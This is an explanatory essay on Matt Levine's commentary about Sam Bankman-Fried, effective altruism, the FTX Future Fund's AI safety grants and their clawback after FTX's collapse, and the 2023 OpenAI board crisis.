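# Matt Levine on effective altruism, Sam Bankman-Fried and AI safety funding

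## Levine, earning to give and FTX before November 2022

Matt Levine writes Money Stuff, a finance column and newsletter at Bloomberg Opinion. The biographical note to his *FTX's Balance Sheet Was Bad* (2022) lists earlier jobs as an investment banker at Goldman Sachs, a mergers lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a clerk at a federal appeals court and an editor of Dealbreaker, a Wall Street news site.

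FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2019 and that went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried said he was making money in order to give it away, and he was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Levine, a finance specialist, questioned him in public twice in 2022, while FTX still looked healthy. In April he asked how people made money in crypto, and in July he asked about Bankman-Fried's giving, among other things. In both conversations, he was asking what kind of business funded the donations.

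### From effective altruism to FTX

John Lanchester, in the London Review of Books, dates effective altruism to 2009, when its founders set up Giving What We Can, an Oxford organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. One of the movement's early ideas was earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income.

The case for earning to give rests on what would have happened otherwise. A doctor who works in a poor country saves lives, but another doctor might have taken the post and saved most of the same people. When a banker gives away a fortune, nearly all of it is extra money for charity, because whoever else would have had the job would probably have kept the money. Lanchester reports the movement's estimate that saving a life costs between $3,000 and $5,000. At the higher figure, donating $5 million over a career saves a thousand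 lives. The law professor Michael Dorf, in *(Re-)Assessing Effective Altruism and Earning to Give After Sam Bankman-Fried*, explains the same idea through comparative advantage. In his example, a hedge-fund manager who is good at ladling soup should still spend the hour at the fund and pay other people to ladle.

Bankman-Fried heard the argument in the autumn of 2012, as a 20-year-old physics student at MIT. William MacAskill, an Oxford academic and co-founder of the movement, emailed him unprompted and explained it to him and a group of Harvard students. Bankman-Fried later told the writer Michael Lewis that it "sort of seemed obviously right to me". Around the same time he applied for an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm whose interviews consist largely of betting games with shifting odds. He worked there from 2014 to 2017 and, by Lanchester's account, gave at least half his earnings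 to effective altruist causes, mainly animal welfare.

He left to trade crypto and founded Alameda Research with Gary Wang, a friend from college. Wealthy effective altruists supplied much of the early capital and wanted a 50% return on it. In 2018 the firm lost money and misplaced several million dollars of tokens, and the rest of the management team tried to remove him. One of them, Tara Mac Aulay, had decided he was dishonest and manipulative. The backers withdrew most of their capital but left him in charge, and his critics quit. Some people in the movement had therefore begun to doubt him about four years before FTX failed.

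Alameda recovered and made $30 million that year on capital of $40 million. The investors took half. Another $5 million went on pay and severance, and after tax Bankman-Fried had about $1.5 million to donate, which he thought was too little. An exchange offered better prospects, since it collects a fee on every trade whichever way prices move. By Lanchester's figures, FTX made $20 million in its first year, $100 million in its second, and $1 billion in 2021. That October, *Forbes* put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $22.5 billion. A profile in FA Magazine, published before the collapse, called him a philosophy-seminar thought experiment come to life, and asked whether pursuing so much money would corrupt a person who wanted it for good ends.

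### Why a donor might gamble

Someone who earns for himself has good reason to be careful. His first million dollars changes his life much more than his tenth, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. But if a donor can save a life with $5,000, he can save another with the next $5,000, for as long as there are people the money can reach. He should therefore be risk-neutral, choosing whatever has the highest expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) and ignoring how widely the outcomes vary.

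Suppose a risk-neutral donor with $1 billion can stake all of it on a game that doubles the money 51% of the time and otherwise loses it all. Each round multiplies his expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2%, so he accepts. If he wins, he faces the same choice and accepts again.

| Rounds played | Chance of having anything left | Wealth if every round is won | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
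| 1 | 51% | $2 billion | $1.02 billion |
| 5 | 3.5% | $32 billion | $1.10 billion |
| 10 | 0.12% | $1,024 billion | $1.22 billion |

After ten rounds the expected value is up by 22%, but all of it comes from the roughly 1 in 840 chance of winning all ten. With enough rounds ruin becomes practically certain, while the expected value keeps growing. The policy also depends heavily on the assumption that each dollar does as much good as the last. If the good done grew only with the square root of the money, the donor would need a 71% chance of winning for even one round to be worth playing.

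The economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a version of this game in January 2022, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then offered a 51% chance of a second Earth against a 49% chance that everything disappears, to be played over and over. Bankman-Fried asked to assume that the two Earths would not affect each other, and otherwise took the hypothetical as given. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, and brought up the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a game has an infinite expected payout but few people would pay much to play it. "Well, not necessarily," Bankman-Fried answered, saying that one might also end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

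He applied the same reasoning to his own money in *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022), an interview recorded that February with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. He guessed that the world could absorb at least $100 billion in donations before good uses ran short, since fighting one tropical disease might take a billion dollars a year. He completely agreed when the host, Rob Wiblin, said that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

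He told 80,000 Hours that he had also decided to start FTX on such a calculation. He thought he had an 80% chance of building a better exchange than the existing ones, but he had no idea how to find customers, and he put the chance of any success at 20%. That made him the most optimistic person at the company. The largest exchanges earned a few billion dollars a year, so even a fifth of that was worth pursuing. Asked how likely he was to give away less than $1 billion in total, he said under 10%, because "something real bad would have to happen".

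The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had met Bankman-Fried some months before the collapse, criticised this reasoning in Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*. He accepted it for small donors. If a hundred people each choose between a guaranteed $1 million for global health and a 10% chance of $15 million, they should all gamble, because the group can expect $150 million instead of $100 million, but a single donor with billions has no group to average over. He also argued that returns clearly diminish in grant-making, community-building and political advocacy, and that projects which lose their funding without warning leave people and work stranded. The last point is the more serious objection, because the simple calculation counts a lost bet as zero, but the result is worse than zero for organisations that have hired staff on a promise of money. Yglesias did not claim to know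 how much this appetite for risk contributed to FTX's failure. Wiblin later published clarifications of his own views on diminishing returns and risk aversion.

### The box

Levine and Bankman-Fried appeared together on Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast, in the autumn of 2021. The hosts, Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway, invited them back in April 2022 for the episode *Sam Bankman-Fried and Matt Levine on How to Make Money in Crypto*. Bankman-Fried said that sophisticated firms might have earned more from yield farming than from trading. Yield farming means depositing tokens in a protocol (a piece of blockchain software), which pays depositors in new tokens of its own. Levine asked him for an intuitive explanation.

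Bankman-Fried asked him to imagine a company that builds a box. The company would probably present it as a protocol that will replace the big banks, but in the example the box does nothing. People put a token in, receive an IOU, and can take the token out again. The protocol then issues an "X token", whose holders can vote on what to do with any proceeds from the box. It gives a large share of these tokens free to people who keep money in the box. He then supposed that the market values all the X tokens at $20 million.

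Levine interrupted to say that the value should be zero from first principles. Bankman-Fried conceded that anyone could make such a box in five minutes, and that $180 might be a fair price for the effort. But he said, and Levine agreed, that in practice people would see the token on Twitter and it would have a $20 million valuation.

At that price, with $100 million in the box and $16 million of X tokens handed out over a year, depositors earn 16%. Traders notice and add money until the box holds $200 million. On its own this would halve the return, since twice as much money now shares the same tokens. But onlookers take the $200 million as evidence that the box is valuable, decide that $20 million is far too low for its token, and bid the token up to $130 million. The return is now about 60% a year by Bankman-Fried's figures, another $300 million arrives, and the cycle "goes to infinity.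 And then everyone makes money." The box never earns anything from outside, so the returns depend on the token's price, which is justified only by the deposits those returns attract.

"I think of myself as like a fairly cynical person," Levine said, adding that Bankman-Fried's description of yield farming was much more cynical than Levine's own would have been. He summed up Bankman-Fried's position as "well, I'm in the Ponzi business and it's pretty good". A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Weisenthal added that nothing in the story had an economic purpose. Bankman-Fried called that a reasonable response and said the description had a "depressing amount of validity". Bloomberg also published the exchange separately as *Sam Bankman-Fried Described Yield Farming and Left Matt Levine Stunned*.

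When Levine asked whether any of this could last, Bankman-Fried added that the holder of a token that everyone prices at a billion dollars could post it as collateral, borrow real dollars and never repay them. The lender would keep the token, and the borrower would have turned it into cash. Alloway then asked more generally where crypto's value comes from, and no one took up the point about borrowing.

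Levine later returned to sustainability, suggesting that Bitcoin might keep its value because enough people accept it as a store of value, whereas people care about a box only for the yield it pays that day. Bankman-Fried agreed that many boxes collapse once people lose interest. But he said he had been "a little facetious", because the most popular protocols, such as the exchange Uniswap and the lender Aave, had actual products, and the giveaways had begun as a sideshow to them. He compared the giveaways to food-delivery companies losing money on every order while investors pay for their growth, in the hope that a real business will be left at the end. The full interview is less of an admission than the famous excerpt, since he was describing other people's tokens and thought that some of them had value.

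Levine described the interview differently from the many people who, after FTX failed, went back to it as a confession that everyone had missed. On Odd Lots' *Matt Levine on the Collapse of Alameda and FTX*, recorded on 16 November 2022, he said it was not so shocking for the head of a centralised exchange to call much of decentralised finance a Ponzi scheme, since the two compete. He had heard a man who made money from trading and did not vouch for what people traded, much as many people in traditional finance do not vouch for every company whose stock they trade. "I sort of was like, this is a market structure guy," he said. In the unedited recording, Odd Lots' *Matt Levine on the Collapse of FTX and Alameda* (2022), he adds that "cynicism" was his word in hindsight and that at the time he would have said something like "agnosticism". The edited transcript omits this qualification.

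In a passage that Yglesias quoted in Slow Boring, Levine wrote that he "came away from that conversation bullish on FTX and Bankman-Fried". He thought an exchange should be run by a clear-eyed trader who matched buyers with sellers for a fee, not by a true believer in crypto. Yglesias had drawn the same conclusion at the time, and thought of FTX as a shop selling shovels in a gold rush.

These recollections date from after the failure, when Levine had reason to explain why he had not been more alarmed, but they fit what he recalled of his other writing from that autumn. In Columbia Law School's *Beyond Unprecedented* (2023), he described a long *Businessweek* piece on crypto, published a couple of weeks before FTX collapsed. In it, he had credited smart people from traditional finance with building interesting trading platforms, but doubted that most of the things traded there were more than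 "gambling contracts". The weakness of his April inference is that candour about other people's tokens is some evidence of an exchange operator's judgement as a trader, but hardly evidence of how he looks after customers' deposits, which nobody on the podcast had asked about.

### The question of July 2022

Levine interviewed Bankman-Fried again on 19 July 2022, at the Bloomberg Crypto Summit. Crypto prices had fallen sharply, and Bankman-Fried had been rescuing failing firms. In Bloomberg's *Matt Levine Weighs In on the Post-FTX Crypto Ecosystem* (2022), Levine recalled him saying, roughly, that he would "incinerate" a relatively small amount of money if that helped. Levine thought this was sensible for a company with plenty of capital but a terrible decision for one without it.

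Levine also asked about Bankman-Fried's giving, and reproduced the question in his column of 14 November 2022, *FTX's Balance Sheet Was Bad*. He had suggested that Bankman-Fried's work amounted to "funneling money from people who are going to use it poorly", meaning gamblers, to animal charities, pandemic preparedness and Joe Biden. He asked whether that view was too cynical or not cynical at all.

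Bankman-Fried's reply is harder to find than the question. Bloomberg reporter Olga Kharif listed the session's main points on the company's live blog, and Gunnar reposted her entry to a mailing list in *FBI, what on Earth was happening back in 2022*. Her list covers the rescues, the bankrupt hedge fund Three Arrows Capital, and Bankman-Fried's assurances that FTX kept its treasury in dollars and did not let customers' accounts go negative, but it includes no answer about charity.

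Levine explained in the November column that his question had assumed FTX and Alameda made a lot of money from fees and from spreads, the gaps between the prices at which a market-maker buys and sells. On that assumption they were "legitimately taking money from gamblers and using it for charity". That was reasonable to believe about an exchange that had made $1 billion the year before. Levine still believed part of it in January 2026, when he recalled the question in *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism* and called FTX "a wildly lucrative business, run sloppily by inexperienced young people".

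The arrangement has critics even when it is honest. Dorf imagines a man who is equally good at making balloon animals and cracking safes. If only the total of good and harm counts, he should rob banks and give the proceeds to the world's poor, because the depositors lose little and the recipients gain a lot. Dorf expects most readers to reject this, and concludes that earning to give is defensible when the business itself is ethical. FTX as Levine's question described it was less bad than bank robbery, since its customers had chosen to gamble and could expect to get back whatever they had not lost. By the time he wrote the column, billions of dollars of their deposits were missing, and he suggested that "not cynical enough" might have been the right answer in July.

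## FTX's money for AI safety and the collapse of November 2022

In July 2022, Levine asked whether FTX was moving gamblers' money to good causes. One of the main channels for doing so was the Future Fund, which the FTX Foundation, the company's philanthropic arm, had launched on 28 February that year. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, a goal that came from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could distribute up to $1 billion.

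Nick Beckstead was the chief executive. His team consisted of Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, who had explained earning to give to Bankman-Fried ten years earlier and who later described himself as an unpaid adviser to the fund. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the foundation's money, and the FTX Future Fund also listed major contributions from Gary Wang, Alameda head Caroline Ellison and FTX executive Nishad Singh. The fund's interests included pandemics, economic growth, effective altruism itself and AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

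### How the fund gave money away

The fund held an open call for three weeks, and more than 1,700 people and organisations applied. It accepted 69 of them, about 4%.

The fund also tried regranting, which let chosen outsiders award grants. More than 100 regrantors received budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the fund's staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, and usually decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how well they chose. By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Staff also chose 25 grants and investments themselves, which accounted for more than half of the money.

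The FTX Future Fund (2022) published its totals that June. The AI figures for staff-led grants below come from subtracting the other two rows from the total, so they are approximate.

| Method | Grants and investments | Amount | Of which AI | AI amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | about $4 million |
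| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Effective altruism projects received $34 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. A later tally of the fund's public database gives about $32 million for AI safety between February and August, though this could be too high if some of the grants were never paid. Even so, $32 million was a large sum for the field at the time. Open Philanthropy, probably the biggest funder of AI safety, spent about $46 million on it in all of 2023.

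The largest AI regrant that the fund described was $5 million for Ought, a research organisation. According to *ftx grants*, a saved copy of the fund's grant list, the money was to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought wanted people to supervise the steps such a system takes to reach an answer, because they may be unable to judge the answer itself. A Cornell mathematician and his students and collaborators received $1.5 million to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Up to $490,000 paid for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students. AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform people.

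Some universities struggled with the fund's informality. In a comment under the launch post, an administrator at the University of California, Santa Cruz asked for proof that the foundation legally existed and for documents showing its charitable status. The administrator posted again months later, which led another reader to presume that nobody had answered. This is weak evidence of anything worse than haste, but the fund was asking universities to accept six- and seven-figure sums.

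### The Anthropic investment

FTX's largest payment to an AI organisation was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, a company that develops language models and presents safety as its purpose. Bankman-Fried led the funding round in 2022. Unlike a grant, the investment came with shares, which FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold.

The New York Times counted more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, a total that combines investment and grants. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reports that $500 million of this was the Anthropic investment. About 94% of the total therefore bought a stake in one company. The other organisations shared roughly $30 million, which is close to the $32 million tally of the fund's AI safety grants.

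### The tokens and the missing dollars

In the days before FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November, it sent potential investors a balance sheet, hoping for a rescue. The Financial Times reported on it the next day. In his Monday column, *FTX's Balance Sheet Was Bad*, Levine described the spreadsheet as "full of the howling of ghosts" and warned that looking at it too long would drive a reader insane.

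His main example was Serum, a crypto token that he said FTX had made up. He compared ways a company might back $16 billion that it owes in dollars. Holding $16 billion in dollars is fine. Holding it in Bitcoin is very risky but understandable. Holding "magic beans" that the company bought for $16 billion is very bad. FTX's case was stranger still, because it had invented the beans itself and paid nothing for them.

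Suppose a company holds $100 of a customer's money and creates 1,000 tokens. It sells ten of them for $1 each and keeps 990, which it values at $990. On paper it can repay the customer almost ten times over. But to raise the $100, it must find buyers for 100 tokens at $1, and it has only found buyers for ten. The price will probably also fall just when the company needs the money, since people who doubt the company will doubt its token too. The box that Bankman-Fried had described to Levine in April had the same weakness, because a few buyers set the market price and a large holder could not sell all its tokens at that price.

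The tokens also don't explain what happened to the customer's $100, because creating them cost nothing. Levine emphasized this point most, writing that spending $5 billion of customers' money on Serum would have been horrible, but that FTX could not have done it because nobody had $5 billion of Serum to sell. FTX had at some point held something like $16 billion for customers, and most of what was left was tokens that had never cost anything like that much.

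Levine said he did not know where the money had gone. The leading story was that FTX had given it to Alameda, which lost it. He thought it made most sense that Alameda lost money first, in the crypto crash of that spring and summer, and that FTX then used customers' deposits to prop it up. The New York Times reported that Ellison gave Alameda's staff a similar account. She said Alameda had borrowed money and spent some of it on venture investments. When lenders asked for their money back after the crash, Alameda no longer had it readily available, so the company repaid them with FTX customers' funds.

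Three days after the bankruptcy, when hardly anyone outside FTX had seen its accounts, Levine listed six possible explanations for the missing money. One was that FTX and Alameda "were funneling customer money into effective altruism". He noted that Bankman-Fried seemed to have given generously to effective altruist charities, to research on AI and pandemics, and to Democratic candidates. He also pointed to the balance sheet's $500 million entry for Anthropic, which he described as a venture investment in an AI safety company. In this passage he suggested that his July question might have been "not cynical enough".

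### Could charity account for the shortfall?

Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million. This total is the donors' own and covers every cause, not only AI safety. The Anthropic figure of $500 million is firmer, since Levine found it on the balance sheet and The New York Times gave the same amount. FTX also spent about $93 million on politics, which belongs in the sum because Levine's explanation included political candidates.

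The size of the shortfall matters most, and early estimates were far too low. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* put the lost client funds at "at least $1 billion" in December 2022. The donations and the Anthropic stake together would equal 69% of $1 billion, which would make effective altruism look like a good answer to Levine's question. But later accounts put the missing customer money at $8 billion to $10 billion.

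| Spending | Amount | Share of $8 billion | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants to August 2022 | $32 million | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| All reported philanthropy | $190 million | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Philanthropy and Anthropic | $690 million | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Philanthropy, Anthropic and politics | $783 million | 9.8% | 7.8% |

Even with political spending included, the total is under a tenth of the shortfall. If Bankman-Fried had given nothing away and never invested in Anthropic, FTX would still have been more than $7 billion short, so effective altruism does not explain where most of the money went.

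PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) noted that prosecutors alleged Bankman-Fried was giving away customers' funds. The comparison cannot show whose money paid for the gifts, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a trading firm borrows $100 million to buy shares in a start-up and later repays the lender out of customers' deposits. The customers have then paid for the shares, even though no deposit reached the start-up. In the same way, a company that gives away its trading fees and covers its running costs with deposits can truthfully say that its donations came from fees. The percentages also don't measure motive, since a person could take $8 billion hoping to give away far more later.

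### Did the ideas encourage the fraud?

Within days of the bankruptcy, Kahn (2022) wrote in Fortune that the collapse had called into question the philosophy behind the giving. Vox went further and blamed "profound philosophical errors". Bankman-Fried's interviews about risk offer some support for this view. Someone who would keep staking the world on a 51% chance of doubling it, and who judges acts only by their results, might also think it worth risking other people's deposits for a large enough expected gain.

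Ellison, however, described a firm that could not repay its lenders and used its customers' money to survive, which people with no philanthropic plans have also done. The fraud also destroyed the money that Bankman-Fried meant to donate and damaged the causes he supported, but this is limited evidence against an altruistic motive, because the outcome does not show what odds he thought he faced. The interviews show that he had an argument for taking extreme risks, but not that he used it when he decided to take deposits.

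MacAskill responded on Twitter soon after the bankruptcy. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used deposits to bail out Alameda, and said that if they had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned" the principles of effective altruism. He wrote that the movement had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that its members should reject the idea that the ends justify the means. He cited passages from his own book *What We Owe the Future* and from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, along with an essay in which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had called maximisation perilous. These warnings show that prominent effective altruists had not endorsed fraud for good causes, and that some of them already saw how people could misuse their ideas. MacAskill himself had once thought worries about such misuse speculative and unlikely, but now wrote that he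 had probably been wrong. In April 2024, *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) gathered his lessons and updates from two podcast interviews.

Kerry Vaughan made a different criticism, based on what friends of his in the movement had seen while working at Alameda in its early days. Another forum member summarised his Twitter thread as a claim that Bankman-Fried had behaved very unethically before and that the movement had covered it up. In the discussion under the resignation letter by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, Vaughan clarified that he was not accusing the movement's leaders or the Future Fund's staff of knowing about the fraud. Other forum members asked MacAskill why he had stayed close to Bankman-Fried after the managers' revolt of 2018. These criticisms concern whom the movement trusted, and they could be right even if its philosophy had nothing to do with the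 fraud.

The law firm Mintz later investigated what some of these people had known. Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation that housed 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the firm, which held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. According to *EV updates*, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the criminal fraud. Effective Ventures acknowledged that this was not the only concern, but did not publish the details. The finding therefore leaves open how much its leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried's conduct in 2018 and what they thought of it.

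### What became of the grants

The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, the day before the bankruptcy filing (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some researchers had already made plans that relied on money that never arrived. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters investigation, reported that at least 20 researchers at top universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each, and that university projects had received more than $13 million in total. Some grantees were trying to repay the money before anyone ordered them to.

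They had reason to worry about clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company legally recovers money it paid out before it failed. Gifts are easier to claw back than purchases because the company received nothing of similar value in return. The FTX estate (the bankrupt company under court-supervised managers) could most easily recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, but it could also pursue earlier ones.

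The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, had received $1.25 million. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), the center said that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and promised to set it aside. It called the decision straightforward for it, since it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have begun. In 2024 it reported that it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative expenses.

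Open Philanthropy filled some of the gaps. Its *Alignment Research Center* lists a November 2022 grant of $1.25 million to the centre, exactly the amount the centre had promised to give up. Open Philanthropy described the grant as general support over two years and did not mention FTX, so the match suggests a replacement but does not prove one. Through a programme expressly for people affected by the Future Fund's collapse, it also recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, and it funded organisations separately.

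The estate had more trouble with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and in October 2023 asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the centre in 2022. PYMNTS quoted the estate as saying that the centre had refused to account for the payments voluntarily, and that a phone call in August and emails in early October had not settled the matter. The estate was asking for documents and information at this stage, and the filing was not a finding that the centre had done anything wrong.

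Effective Ventures repaid much more. Its British and American bodies settled with the estate in late 2023 for $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million, according to a Charity Commission statement quoted in *habryka's quick takes*, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American body. Effective Ventures said that all the money had either come from FTX or been allocated to the settlement with the original donors' knowledge and support. It then began to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly because the events of 2022 had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many within one legal structure. BERI, another nonprofit grantee, also returned all of its FTX funds.

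By the spring of 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to an independent examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, whose report Open Philanthropy summarised for grantees. The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations and started with the largest. They concluded that the smallest were not worth pursuing, because legal costs would probably exceed the recoveries. But Open Philanthropy's legal team knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

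Organisations that had spent their grants were in a harder position, as the Alignment Research Center had expected. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had received around $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. Lightcone says that it offered the estate a large fraction of its remaining assets and cash, and that the estate rejected the offer without proposing another figure and then took legal action.

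The general deadline for new claims under US bankruptcy law passed in November 2024, two years after the filing. A letter demanding repayment did not extend it. Grantees were still at risk of having to repay if the estate had already filed a complaint against them or if they had signed an agreement to suspend the time limit. Grantees outside the United States could in principle face claims for longer under their own countries' laws, and one in New Zealand was waiting for a six-year limit to expire.

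## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 and effective altruism

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023. Two weeks later effective altruism was in the news again because of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business valued at $86 billion. On Friday 17 November the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in solidarity. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them both. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of the 700 or so employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman returned on Tuesday night under a new board.

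### The directors and their ties

The board had six members when it acted.

| Director | Position | Link to effective altruism | Part in the firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked at Open Philanthropy | Voted for it |
| Tasha McCauley | Entrepreneur | On the board of Effective Ventures UK | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of Quora | None direct; on the board of Asana, whose co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds Open Philanthropy | Voted for it |
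| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None established | Voted for it, then backed Altman's return |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None established | Lost his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | None established | Lost his seat, then resigned |

The Wall Street Journal pointed out Toner's old job. Effective altruists themselves noted McCauley's seat at Effective Ventures UK, the charity that settled with the FTX estate soon afterwards.

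In 2017 Open Philanthropy also granted OpenAI about $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, joined OpenAI's board. In a comment under Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023), the writer Gwern said that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy in and could have provided the money himself, and that Open Philanthropy had let the arrangement lapse after the first three years. Another commenter was fairly confident that Toner had replaced Karnofsky. If so, a former Open Philanthropy employee held its old seat in 2023, but Open Philanthropy no longer controlled the seat.

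Toner and McCauley made up a third of the board partly because three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, had left that year. Semafor reported that Altman had pushed Hoffman out. Gwern doubted that "EA" was the right label for the four who fired Altman, and used it only for the sake of argument.

### The case against effective altruism

Fortune made the comparison with FTX on the Monday after the firing. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, noted that two start-ups run by men called Sam had imploded in successive Novembers, and that both had links to the movement. He described effective altruists as among the loudest advocates of guardrails on AI, and said their influence extended to OpenAI through Toner and McCauley. He also quoted two harsher critics. The technology writer James Ball had begun his critique of OpenAI's management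 structure under the heading "It all starts with effective altruism". Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a mocking name for people who want to slow AI down.)

Armstrong's claim was conditional, and Roberts wrote that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed. His firmest prediction was that the episode would make effective altruism less popular, which could happen even if the movement had not caused the firing. The next day, also in Fortune, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) gave the movement only "a supporting role". The Wall Street Journal went further, saying in a headline that a "fervent belief" had split Silicon Valley and fuelled the blowup.

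The Journal also reported that effective altruism had become a problem inside OpenAI before the firing, particularly after Bankman-Fried's conviction. Some of the worry concerned Toner, who in October had published an academic paper praising the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival in which FTX had invested. Executives discussed her in a Slack channel that Sutskever could read, and talked of ridding OpenAI of its associations with the movement. This is good evidence that the association affected how executives saw Toner, but much weaker evidence about why she voted to fire Altman.

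OpenAI's lawyers returned to these connections two years later, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company over its shift towards profit. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, records the attorney Sarah Eddy asking Sutskever about them. Toner and Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who works at Anthropic with her brother Dario. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association with Open Philanthropy. The questions raise the suspicion that Toner, as a director of OpenAI, was favouring Anthropic, but her former job at Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's marriage do not show that she was.

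Platformer was more sympathetic to effective altruism. It argued that effective altruists had worried about advanced AI long before most people could use a language model, and that OpenAI's directors were supposed to put safe development ahead of money. But it thought the board had "overplayed its hand" and failed as a steward of the institution.

### Levine on the board, the staff and the money

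Levine wrote about the crisis as a problem of corporate control. In his column of 20 November, which Aspan quoted, he wrote that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, "But they have the money". The directors could keep legal control of OpenAI for as long as they liked, but there would be little point if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft.

The investors had agreed to this arrangement. OpenAI capped their profits. Under a cap of ten times, for example, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $10 million. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, Levine imagined the structure working exactly as designed. OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, the board pays investors their capped return and says "bye", and the investors wail but have no legal recourse. The superintelligence then solves humanity's problems, and capitalism ends.

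The next day Levine wrote about the employees in *OpenAI*, an item subtitled "Nonprofit governance". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its staff answer to the board, which is responsible for the mission. The staff are often more devoted to the cause than the directors, who only come in for occasional meetings, but the staff also have rent to pay. Levine gave the example of a charity for the homeless that must choose between spending a dollar on food or on salaries. The staff may prefer salaries, and the board has to manage that conflict.

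The conflict was sharper at OpenAI because its mission was conditional. Levine described the aim as being first to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks), but only if OpenAI could do so safely. The people talented and driven enough to be first will usually be more enthusiastic about AI than that mission calls for, while people who are very nervous about AI probably won't be first. A board therefore hires the enthusiasts and watches them closely, and the enthusiasts see the board as outsiders who don't understand the work they are interfering with. OpenAI's staff were also about to be able to sell their equity at the $86 billion valuation, so stopping the work could cost them a lot of money.

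This explained a line in the employees' letter that shocked many readers. The staff wrote that the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Levine agreed that in principle it could be. He wrote that if the AI is unsafe, "you delete the code and burn down the building", and that only the board can make that decision, because the staff are too invested in the work.

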